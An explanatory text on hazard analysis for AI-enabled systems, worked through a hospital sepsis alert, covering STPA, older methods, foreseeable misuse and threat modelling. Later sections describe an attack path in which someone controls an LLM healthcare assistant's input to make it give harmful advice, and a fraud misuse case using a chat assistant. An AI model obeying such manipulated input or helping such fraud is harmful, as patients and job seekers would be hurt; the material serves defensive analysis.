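System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) builds on Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control. The method has four steps. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for AI systems that learn by trial and error, adds a fifth step, writing safety requirements.

#### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas set three tests for a hazard. It must be a state of the whole system, it must lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and people must want to prevent it. An aircraft in flight could crash, but it fails the last test because flying is its purpose. "Brake failure" fails the first because it is only one of several reasons why a vehicle might not stop in time, and an analyst who starts from it may never consider others, such as a wet road.

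Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means, and against listing more than about ten. The sepsis alert has five:

- H1: A patient with sepsis goes untreated for longer than the hospital's time limit. [L1]
- H2: A patient without sepsis receives treatment for it. [L1, L3]
- H3: Staff are busy with alerts while a more urgent patient waits. [L1, L3]
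- H4: Patients in one ethnic group wait longer for treatment than equally ill patients in another. [L1, L2]
- H5: People with no part in a patient's care can see the patient's risk score. [L2]

Analysts then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. For H1, the constraint is that patients with sepsis must receive treatment within the time limit. If a patient has waited too long, a second constraint requires staff to find out and start treatment at once. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because analysts who wrote "install a better model" at this point might overlook something cheaper, such as more frequent observations.

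Published analyses do not always distinguish hazards from causes. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to study how clinicians work with diagnostic software. Their first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the software. By the handbook's tests this is a cause, and the hazard is a patient with the wrong diagnosis. The distinction matters because the matching constraint, that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the software, is not something a designer can build or a tester can measure. Hagiwara and colleagues did limit their analysis to the interaction between clinician and software, so over-reliance is a state of the system as they defined it. But they deliberately left out data quality and faults in the algorithm, and a hospital that copied their list would have to add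 these.

#### The control diagram

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to steer something else. It sends *control actions*, such as orders, down the diagram and receives *feedback* from below. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which can be wrong. Engineers call this picture a *process model* in a machine and a *mental model* in a person.

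An arrow from a doctor to a nurse means that the doctor can instruct the nurse, not that the nurse will follow the instruction. Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by asking what it must know to carry out its responsibilities. The same information for the sepsis alert fits in a table, with the most senior controller at the top.

| Controller | Control actions | What the controller must know | Feedback |
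|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Sets the observation interval, staffing, and rules for responding to alerts | Whether patients with sepsis are getting treatment in time | Audits and incident reports |
| Supplier | Updates the model and sets the alert threshold | Which cases the model misses | Counts of alerts that staff accepted or dismissed |
| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | Whether the patient has sepsis | Nurse's call, examination and test results |
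| Nurse | Observes the patient and calls a doctor | Whether the patient is getting worse | Vital signs, the patient's appearance and the alert |

The table already shows a flaw in what the supplier is told. It needs to know which cases the model misses, but it receives only counts of alerts, and a missed case produces no alert.

#### Unsafe control actions

The analysts then consider four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the action, give it when it would do harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The fourth applies only to actions that have a duration.

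| How the action can be unsafe | Nurse calls a doctor | Nurse observes a patient closely |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not call when a patient has signs of sepsis [H1] | Does not start when a patient is getting worse [H1] |
| Given | Calls about a stable patient while the doctor is treating a more urgent one [H3] | Watches a stable patient while another gets worse [H3] |
| Wrong time or order | Calls hours after the signs appear [H1] | Starts only once the patient is in shock [H1] |
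| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a call is a single act | Stops when the alert clears, although the patient still has signs of sepsis [H1] |

A complete entry names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. An example is "The nurse does not call a doctor when a patient has signs of sepsis and no alert has appeared [H1]." The context is essential because not calling a doctor is the right decision for most patients.

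The context must also describe the real situation, not what the nurse believes. An entry that read "when the nurse thinks the patient is well" would already assume a cause, and the analysts might miss the case where the nurse knows the patient is ill but cannot find a phone. They keep an entry even if another safeguard exists, such as a doctor's evening round, because in STPA they consider the worst case, in which the safeguard fails too.

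#### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of reason, which apply to people as well as machines. The nurse may have collapsed, may be following a bad rule (such as "call only after an alert"), may have received a harmful instruction from a senior colleague, or may be wrong about the patient's condition. The analysts also consider how a correct action could fail to take effect, for instance if the nurse calls but the doctor's pager has a flat battery. Security versions of STPA add attackers to the possible causes at this step.

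A wrong picture of the situation often comes from missing feedback. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, a 2021 review, gives an example. Hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid a patient loses, so an AI system may recommend more fluid when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this step is to list separate factors, such as "late readings" and "busy nurse", instead of describing how they combine. In one possible scenario for the sepsis alert, an assistant writes a patient's temperature and blood pressure on paper, then leaves to help someone else before entering them. The newest readings in the record are six hours old, so the model does not calculate a new score. The screen shows no alert, just as it would if the model had calculated a low risk.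 The nurse takes this as a good sign and does not call a doctor.

The table follows this one case through all the steps.

| Step | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Loss | L1: A patient dies or suffers injury. |
| Hazard | H1: A patient with sepsis goes untreated for longer than the hospital's time limit. |
| Control action | The nurse calls a doctor. |
| Unsafe control action | The nurse does not call a doctor when a patient has signs of sepsis and no alert has appeared. |
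| Constraint | The nurse must call a doctor when a patient has signs of sepsis, whether or not an alert has appeared. |
| Loss scenario | The readings are out of date, the model calculates no score, and the nurse mistakes the lack of an alert for a low risk. |
| Safety requirement | When a patient's newest full set of vital signs is more than four hours old, the ward screen must show "not assessed" beside the patient's name within five minutes. |
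| Test | Testers withhold readings for 50 simulated patients. The label must appear on time for all 50. |

The analysts enter this row in the hazard log and leave its rating and owner blank for now. No accuracy test of the model would have led them to this requirement, because the model produces no output in this scenario. But the requirement does not protect a patient whom the model has assessed and missed. That scenario leads to the same unsafe action and needs its own requirement.

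### Putting numbers on clinical hazards

A requirement about a screen is easy to test, but one about treatment is harder to write because doctors disagree about where danger begins. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to write such requirements for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They used AMLAS, a method that links a system's hazards to requirements for its machine-learning component.

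Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions numerically. One was to give no vasopressors and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour to a patient whose average arterial pressure was below 55 mmHg. In a large set of intensive care records, doctors had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points (about 2.2%). The AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for each such decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

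Some of these decisions may have been reasonable. There is no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. But if a hospital wanted to rule them out, a penalty in training would not be enough. It would also need a separate check to block them, because the retrained program still recommended them almost 19,000 times.

### What changes when the system contains AI

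Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, whose capabilities are largely fixed and where everybody agrees on what counts as an accident. Rismani and colleagues tested how well it suits AI by applying it to three systems that differ in the type of model and in the role people have. One researcher led all three analyses, followed the handbook, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

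The researcher relied mainly on a published article and conversations with the system's developers to analyze a warning system for sepsis in premature infants. For automated insulin dosing, the researcher met regularly with two specialists for months. The analysis of the image generator drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Each analysis used three system boundaries, with a control diagram for each boundary.

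| System | Model and human role | Losses | One of the problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal sepsis warning | Linear regression; a clinician decides | Life or health, time, the physician's reputation, privacy | The training data may contain signs that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. |
| Automated insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning; no human in the loop | Life or health, quality of life, efficiency, money | Training may reward quick falls in blood sugar at the expense of long-term health. |
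| Text-to-image storyboarding | Generative model; an artist uses it as a tool | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation | The team that sets rules for filtering training data may deliver them too late. |

The problem in the first row made the Epic Sepsis Model look better than it was. An analyst can find this problem before any patient is at risk by asking how the training data were produced, but an accuracy test on the same data would not reveal it.

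Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps but widened the losses beyond injury and damage to include harms such as lost privacy or an image generator that represents only some kinds of people. Stating the losses first lets others see what is missing and object, though it does not ensure that analysts think of everything.

They also let the AI's position in the control diagram depend on whether clinicians must use it. If physicians are free to ignore the neonatal warning, they are at the top of the diagram and the warning is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the warning is above them and each alarm is a control action, which can be missing, false, late or too frequent. The sepsis alert would also move up if management ordered nurses to call a doctor at every alert. The analysts would then add an entry for an alert that makes a nurse call a doctor away from a more urgent patient.

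Leveson and Thomas do not worry much about such distinctions, because an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same problem among the loss scenarios. Analysts would find a missing alarm either way, but placing the alert above the nurse in the control structure also leads them to ask who may overrule it.

The third change concerns AI systems whose capabilities change after release. Retraining, an update or a new use can leave the safeguards out of date. Suppose the supplier retrains the sepsis model to give warnings six hours earlier. Nurses will now see alerts for patients who look well, and may learn to dismiss them, even though nothing has broken and the model may even be more accurate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI, addresses this problem with the constraint that safeguards must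 always match the deployed model's actual capabilities.

The case studies are good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but weaker evidence that it finds the hazards that matter most. Nobody compared the results with later accidents, and the neonatal warning still ran in the background, with no clinicians acting on it. The insulin case also suggests that listing a wider range of losses is not enough to find social or ethical risks. For the working pump, the researchers found 17 unsafe control actions, none directly related to those risks, even though the losses included quality of life. They had defined only two hazards, too large a dose and too small a dose, and every unsafe action had to lead to one of them.

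### Three older methods

The older methods look for failures or for departures from a design. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a paper on connected vehicles, describes three of the most common: failure modes and effects analysis, which works from the bottom up; fault tree analysis, which works from the top down; and HAZOP, which goes through a process step by step.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the system's components and the ways each can fail. For each failure, the team records the likely cause, the effects on the whole system and how anyone would notice. For the sepsis alert, the components would include the network link, the server and the ward screen. If the link fails, the model gets no new readings and alerts stop, but nobody notices because there are also no alerts when no patient shows signs of sepsis. The team would find this failure but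 would probably miss the readings left on paper, because no component failed.

FMEA also suits the model itself poorly. Khlaaf points out that the method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software errors are systematic. A model that misses sepsis in patients whose medicine slows the heart will keep missing it until someone changes the model. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI-based systems. That goes too far if it includes the equipment around the model, since servers and screens still fail at random.

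A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works down to its causes. Analysts join causes with an AND gate if they must all occur together, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. In a simplified tree for H1, a patient goes untreated if no alert appears AND no call reaches a doctor. No alert appears if the model misses the case OR the readings are out of date OR the screen freezes. No call reaches a doctor if the nurse is too busy OR is reassured by the lack of an alert. The smallest combinations of causes that produce the event are called minimal cut sets. Each one here contains one cause of the missing alert and one cause of the missing call, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 of them.

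The tree is particularly good at revealing a cause that appears on both sides. If one network failure both cuts the model off from new readings and disables the ward's phones, it can cause the event alone, and the hospital has less protection than it thought. But, as with the radiologists, analysts cannot just multiply the probabilities of the two causes in a cut set, because the first failure may make the second more likely when a nurse is reassured by the lack of an alert. The tree also covers only the event at its top, so H2 would need a separate tree.

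The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began in the chemical industry. A team divides a process into steps, called nodes, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to what should happen at each one. At the node where an alert reaches the nurse, "more" could mean so many alerts that the nurse stops reading them. "Other than" could mean an alert beside the wrong patient's name, an error that does not appear in the STPA row or the fault tree above.

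HAZOP guide words describe departures from the design, so a team may never question the design itself. For example, the sepsis alert treats readings as current for four hours, which could be too long for a patient who is getting worse quickly. The team would find no deviation on a ward that follows this rule. The safety requirement in the STPA example uses the same four-hour limit, so the analysts should ask clinicians to justify it.

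### Choosing a method

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. However, they developed STPA, and they cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence. Hagiwara and colleagues also favour STPA because it explicitly models how people interact with AI. They rate HAZOP as moderate in this respect and AMLAS as minimal. These ratings describe what each method can represent, but experiments that compare methods and analysts are better evidence of what teams find when they use a method.

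For most AI-assisted systems, STPA is still the best method to start with, because so many of their hazards come from people and software that are working normally. It also needs no failure rates and can begin before the design is settled. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which describes an AI aid for operators, argues for analysing safety early, when changes are still easy to make, and treats STPA as a complement to the older methods.

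FMEA is the better choice for equipment whose parts are known, especially if nobody would notice a failure. A fault tree is worth the effort when one event is so serious that analysts need to know every combination of events that could cause it. HAZOP suits a settled procedure with clear steps and a team that can meet to go through them. For the sepsis alert, a sensible plan would be to use STPA for the whole system, FMEA for the network link, server and screen, and a fault tree for H1 alone.

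### Time and the analyst's judgement

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of STPA: it takes time and expertise, and the results depend on who does it.

In their image-generator case, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three boundaries, or 30 to 36 hours in all, not counting the interviews and the workshop. For many organisations, the larger demand will be on the time of the people who know the work. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* is a 2026 hospital study of a radiotherapy system that adapts to the patient's movements. It needed four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis, and a clinical team made up mainly of two more physicists and two radiation therapists.

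Analysts can limit the work by starting with a simple diagram. Rismani and colleagues recommend three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions for a first attempt. The table of controllers for the sepsis alert lists nine control actions, so asking four questions about each gives 36 questions, many of which take a minute to answer. A hospital that cannot spare staff for a few days to do this analysis may also lack the staff to respond to the alerts.

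The dependence on the analyst is harder to remove. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, meaning that they cover every way a given action can be unsafe. Analysts can still miss an action or a context. If they leave the supplier out of the diagram, they will not ask about updates. The older methods have the same weakness, since an FMEA team can only list the failures it thinks of.

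Better guidance helps to some extent. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal structure for loss scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers see gaps. But Thomas cautions in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare the hazards and scenarios they found. For the sepsis alert, a ward nurse and a software engineer would make a good pair. They should compare their control diagrams first, because a controller missing from one diagram will explain many of the hazards missing from that analyst's list.

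## Finding foreseeable misuse

After logging the hazards of intended use, the analysts review the system again and ask what happens when people use it in other ways. They start with people who mean no harm, such as a nurse in a hurry, and then consider people who do, such as a swindler. The two groups call for different questions because only the second plans its misuse.

### Going through the users' tasks

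The analysts list every task that brings someone into contact with the system, in the order people do them. For each task, they imagine three people: one who knows the rules but is too hurried to follow them, one who is untrained and doesn't know the rules, and one who trusts the system too much and thinks it has made the rules unnecessary. The analysts then write down what each person would do and which hazard could follow.

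For the sepsis alert, the list should include managers, who never see the ward screen but do see monthly figures.

| Task | Hurried | Untrained | Over-trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters vital signs | Retypes the last readings | Leaves out some readings, not knowing that the model needs a full set | Measures less often because no alert has appeared |
| Nurse reads the ward screen | Looks for alerts and overlooks the "not assessed" label | Thinks that no alert means no sepsis | Sees worrying signs but waits, because there is no alert |
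| Nurse responds to an alert | Dismisses it, meaning to come back later | Tells the family that the patient has sepsis | Calls a doctor without looking at the patient |
| Doctor decides on treatment | Orders antibiotics by phone | Relies on the alert for a patient it was not designed for | Stops looking for other causes of the symptoms |
| Manager reads monthly figures | Compares wards by number of alerts alone | Ranks nurses by how they handle alerts | Cuts observation rounds because "the alert covers them" |

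Each cell should describe something an observer could see. "Retypes the last readings" suggests a check for identical values, whereas "is careless" doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The best way to fill in the table is to spend a night on the ward and ask staff what they do when every bed is full, because staff who are asked what the procedure requires will mostly just repeat it.

The user may also be a program. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that check code for security flaws rely too much on another program's assurances. An AI system that reads another's output needs its own row in the table.

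### Over-reliance on advice

Researchers who study how people work with machines use "misuse" more narrowly than safety law does, to mean relying too much on an automated aid. The opposite is "disuse", which means ignoring a useful aid, often after too many false alarms. As *Trusting the Tool* explains, over-reliance produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Analysts should also look for disuse, because measures that reduce one problem can increase the other. If the supplier of the sepsis alert lowers the threshold to catch more cases, nurses will see more false alarms and dismiss more alerts.

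*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows in detail how over-reliance happens. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that looks up medical texts and cites them in its answers. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and either kept or changed their own.

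With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The risk was in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Apparent support also made them more willing to accept good advice. Physicians who had been wrong switched to CORA's correct answer in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and in 17 of 50 without it.

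These groups are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source generously because CORA had already persuaded them. The experiment therefore cannot prove that the citations changed their minds. It also used exam questions instead of patients. But it shows that users can over-trust a system even after looking at its evidence, contrary to the common picture of someone who accepts whatever appears on the screen. These physicians found the evidence convincing and gave up a correct answer, even though they had written it down beforehand, which is a standard remedy for over-reliance.

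Other studies suggest which circumstances to include in a scenario. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made AI advice more influential. Experience made it less influential, although experienced staff may also disregard correct advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and people defer more when the output is harder to check. AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

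Providers often answer such scenarios by promising to train the users. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Some received answers in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and their diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial did not measure how much it helped. But the errors still lowered trained physicians' scores, so an analyst should not delete a scenario just because users will receive training. Screen design can also affect performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, cues about the likely accuracy of each answer raised scores by 7.6 percentage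 points.

There is less evidence on errors of omission. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding. Some readers might have missed the finding without the AI too, so the AI may have influenced them in fewer than 70% of these cases.

Karraz and Shahin hypothesize, without data, that a low sepsis score may lead staff to recheck vital signs less often. This would be particularly harmful because the model depends on those measurements. Fewer measurements would leave it with older readings and fewer chances to raise an alert, and the continued lack of alerts would reassure staff further.

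### Other patients, other purposes and workarounds

People often take a system beyond its intended use without deciding to. The description of the sepsis alert excludes maternity patients. One night the maternity ward is full, and the hospital moves a woman who has just given birth to a general ward. The software scores her the same way as the other patients there, although pregnancy and birth change what counts as a normal pulse or blood pressure.

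People may also use the system for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A bed manager who needs space by noon might look for patients with low scores and send them home first. But the model estimates only the risk of sepsis, so a patient with a low score may still have a failing heart. To find such cases, the analysts take each limit the description sets on the system's use, such as the patients, the wards and the purpose, and ask who might have a reason to ignore it under pressure.

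A workaround is a way of getting past a rule or safeguard to get the work done. For each safeguard, the analysts ask how much extra work it takes to follow, who has to do that work and what the quickest way around it would be. For example, the analysts of the sepsis alert required a "not assessed" label for readings more than four hours old, but a busy nurse can clear it by retyping the old readings as new ones. That would be worse than having no label, because staff who have learned to look for it will take its absence to mean that someone has recently measured the patient. Every new mitigation should therefore go through the task table before the hospital adopts it.

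### Emotional dependence on chat assistants

Analyzing tasks one at a time will not reveal a harm that builds up over months. Suppose a man whose wife has died asks a chat assistant to help him write to her friends. The reply is kind, and he comes back the next evening to talk. Six months later he spends three hours a night with the assistant and has stopped answering the phone. He has broken no rules, and a reviewer who read any single conversation might find nothing wrong with it.

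For this kind of misuse, the analysts describe a history of use over time instead of a single task. They cover how the use begins, what brings the person back, what it displaces, and what happens if the assistant gives bad advice in a crisis or the company changes or withdraws it. They also ask who is most exposed, such as young, lonely or ill people, and whether the product encourages longer use, for instance by sending messages inviting people to return.

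Whether long, intimate conversations with an AI system count as misuse depends on the product. They are the intended use of an app sold as a companion, and dependence is a hazard of that use, but they are foreseeable misuse of an assistant sold for office work. A company that sells a general assistant can at least identify the pattern from how often and how long people talk to the assistant, even if the company does not know why they do.

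### Two scenarios for the sepsis alert

From the task table, the analysts carry the scenarios that lead to a hazard into the log. These are two of them.

| | M1: No alert taken as reassurance | M2: Alert counts used to rank staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A nurse on a general ward | A manager, and the nurses in the ranking |
| What they do | The nurse finds a patient pale and confused, sees no alert and waits for the next round. | The manager ranks nurses by how quickly they accept alerts. Nurses start to click "accept" before they have seen the patient. |
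| Why this is predictable | The alert has caught several cases, and other patients need attention. | The software already records the counts, and nobody wants to come last. |
| How it departs from intended use | The alert should prompt a check. It does not rule out sepsis. | The alert is for patient care, not for judging staff. |
| Hazard | H1 (sepsis goes untreated too long) | H1, and H3 (alerts keep staff from a more urgent patient) |
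| Effect on what others know | The nurse takes fewer readings, so the model has less to work with. | The supplier sees that staff accept nearly every alert and concludes that the threshold is right. |

The "not assessed" label does not help in M1, because the readings are up to date and the model assessed the patient but missed the sepsis.

M2 is easier to overlook because the person who starts it never uses the alert. It also damages information the supplier depends on. A high share of accepted alerts suggested that nurses found them useful before the ranking, but afterwards it may only mean that nurses click quickly. Banning the use of the counts for appraisal might help, but analysts should expect a manager under pressure to look at them anyway.

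### Misuse cases and threat modelling

People who mean harm, unlike people who are merely tired, look for the weakest point in a system. A misuse case is a short account of how such a person gets what they want from the system. Analysts produce these accounts through a wider search called threat modelling. They draw how information moves through the system and mark each boundary where it passes from one party's control to another's, for example from a hospital's records to an outside translation service. At each boundary, they ask what a hostile person could do.

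A good misuse case describes the person, their aim and their means. It then lists the steps and marks the hardest one, because a defence there usually does the most good. It also describes what the system adds to what the person could already do.

Take fraud with a general-purpose assistant. Such fraud has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists an incident in which the AI company Anthropic disclosed that people had misused its model Claude for recruitment fraud, among other things. A misuse case for fraud with false job offers might look like this:

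| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who? | A small criminal group with little technical skill |
| With what aim? | To collect "fees" from thousands of people who are looking for work |
| With what means? | Some money, contact details and a way to receive payments |
| By which steps? | Reach people, win their trust, ask for money, receive it and keep it |
| Where is the hardest step? | Keeping the money, because banks can freeze payments and police can trace them |
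| What does the assistant add? | Fluent, patient conversation in many languages, at very low cost |
| What does it not add? | Bank accounts, or protection from the police |

An AI assistant can make an existing kind of fraud profitable against many more people by reducing the time scammers spend writing to them. As a rough calculation, suppose a group spends ten hours writing to win one person's trust, and one person in 100 pays. The group then spends 1,000 hours on each payment, which is worthwhile only if the payment is large. If the assistant does nine tenths of the writing, the group spends only 100 hours on each payment and can profit from much smaller sums.

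The calculation also helps in deciding where to put defences. Once conversation takes little effort, the group's main difficulty is receiving the money, so banks are well placed to stop the group. The assistant's provider can also help by watching for groups of accounts that hold hundreds of near-identical conversations about job offers.

The analysts' estimate of what the system adds depends on whether they compare it with a competitor's assistant or with no such assistant at all. The second comparison is fairer. Under the first, every provider could argue that its assistant adds nothing because the criminals could use another one, and no provider would have to do anything. How easily the group could switch to another assistant is still worth recording, because it affects how much good a single provider's safeguards can do.

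The sepsis alert is less useful to a criminal, but a curious colleague could misuse it. A hospital porter might want to know how ill a neighbour is. Opening the neighbour's medical record would leave a trace, but reading the score on the ward screen would not. Even the hardest step is easy, and the alert gives the porter information that he or she could not otherwise get without risking detection. The analysts record this under H5, which covers people who can see a patient's risk score but have no part in that patient's care.

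### Attack-defence trees

A misuse case describes one route of attack, but an attacker usually has several. An attack-defence tree shows them together. It resembles a fault tree, except that the event at the top is an attacker's goal and analysts attach defences to the branches.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for a healthcare assistant based on a large language model. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and uses outside tools. The three goals at the top of the trees are interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to those records.

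The steps below each goal combine in three ways. In a burglary, for example, the burglar can come through the door OR the window, and will choose the easier one. To open the door without a noise, the burglar needs the key AND the alarm code, so this is as difficult as getting the harder of the two. To empty the safe, the burglar must first get in and then open it. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this ordered combination a sequential AND. They treat every attack as a sequential AND, in which the attacker first takes steps to gain a foothold and then carries out the attack itself.

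They score how easy each step is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. It multiplies four factors:

Ease = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each step's score depends on whether the attacker can work remotely, how complicated the step is, what access rights it requires and whether someone else has to act, such as by clicking a link. Easier steps score higher, up to a maximum of about 3.89. An OR node in the tree takes the highest score from the nodes directly below it, because the attacker will choose the easiest option. An AND node of either kind takes the lowest, because the attacker has to complete every step, including the hardest.

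Nagaraja and Bahsi score damage only at the goal. The same step can serve several goals. For example, someone who takes over a clinician's account could alter medical advice or read private records. The takeover is equally difficult in both cases, but the damage differs. If analysts scored damage at every step, they would count the same harm several times along a path, and they could not reuse the account takeover part of the tree under another goal.

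The scores for one path to the first goal show how defences combine. On this path, the attacker gains control of the model's input and uses it to make the model give harmful advice.

| Defences | Ease of gaining a foothold | Ease of the attack itself | Ease of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| On the attack itself only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| On every foothold | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
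| On both, with human approval of important actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Defending only one foothold achieves little, because the attacker can take another. The last two rows have the same total, although human approval is among the most expensive defences in the analysis. The harder stage sets the score for the whole path, so further work on the other stage no longer lowers it. Knowing this can save a hospital from paying twice for the same protection. It might still want human approval in case the first barrier turns out to be weaker than expected.

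One weakness of the scores is that many different attacks get exactly 7.5 on the ten-point scale that combines ease and damage. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks that anyone on the internet could attempt with little difficulty, which gives 3.89 for ease, and rated one kind of damage as high for each goal, which gives 3.60 for damage. The sum is rounded up to 7.5. They advise using the scores to compare defences and the tree to see where the effort should go.

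A more serious problem is that the damage score measures harm to information. Altered medical advice and a leak of records therefore both score 3.60, even though altered advice can kill someone. Analysts who use this method should replace its damage score with the losses from their own hazard analysis before they rate the risks.

One of the rules can also make an attack look harder than it is. The difficulty of the attack itself depends on whether most of the footholds are simple or complicated, and a tie counts as complicated. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, but in their own example with two footholds, defending one makes the next stage look harder even though the attacker could still use the other. Assuming that the attacker takes the easiest remaining foothold would be more cautious.

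Logging and alarms do not change the scores, because they do not make an attack harder. They can still limit the damage, so analysts need to record that benefit separately.

### STPA-Sec and wargaming

STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, adds attackers at the final step, so analysts can keep the losses, hazards, control diagram and unsafe control actions they already have. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same flaws in a design, so one mitigation may prevent both. For example, the sepsis alert's "not assessed" label warns the nurse that readings have stopped arriving, whether an assistant forgot to enter them or someone attacked the hospital's network, as long as the ward screen still works.

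Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested the method in a wargame. The imaginary system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base under a single human operator, with AI models interpreting the images and directing the flights. A blue team used STPA-Sec to foresee attacks and choose defences. A red team, which did not know how the system worked inside, used a modified form of the same method. The red team worked out what any such system would have to do and looked for ways to make the system do those things badly.

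Both teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team put loss of life first, while the red team put loss of sensitive information first. Attackers may not aim at what the defenders fear most. The red team also noted that a drone could become uncontrollable, a hazard the blue team had missed.

The red team came up with 21 possible attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. One successful attack exploited a sensible feature. The drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous, so an intruder could lure one away from its route. This attack did not require any malfunction, and a test of how accurately the drones recognised people would not have revealed it.

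Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. In their exercise, however, a careful team using a good method on its own system missed about half of what a second team found. This was a single exercise with one team on each side, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. For at least one attack, nobody could tell whether the defence would hold without trying it in practice.

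A hospital could use this approach on a small scale. It could give the description of the sepsis alert to two people who did not work on the analysis, perhaps a night nurse and someone from the records office, and ask them to spend an afternoon trying to cause each of the five hazards on paper.

### What incident records add

Analysts can also look at what people have already done with similar systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent collection, with 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It combines three public databases and leaves out duplicates and reports without actual harm. A language model labelled each incident from the news reports and had to support every label with a quotation. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

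One of the labels separates intended use from misuse. The model first identifies the system's purpose as the provider presents it, then classifies the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked properly. A case where an error or a biased design caused harm counts as intended use if people were using the system for its purpose. For misuse, the model records whether the organisation running the system, a user or an outsider was responsible. It does not assess whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which Allmendinger and colleagues treat as a question for lawyers.

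These rules are also useful for a hazard log. Under them, a case of sepsis that the model misses counts as harm from intended use, and ranking nurses counts as misuse by the organisation running the system. An analyst who records who departs from the intended use can see who is able to prevent it.

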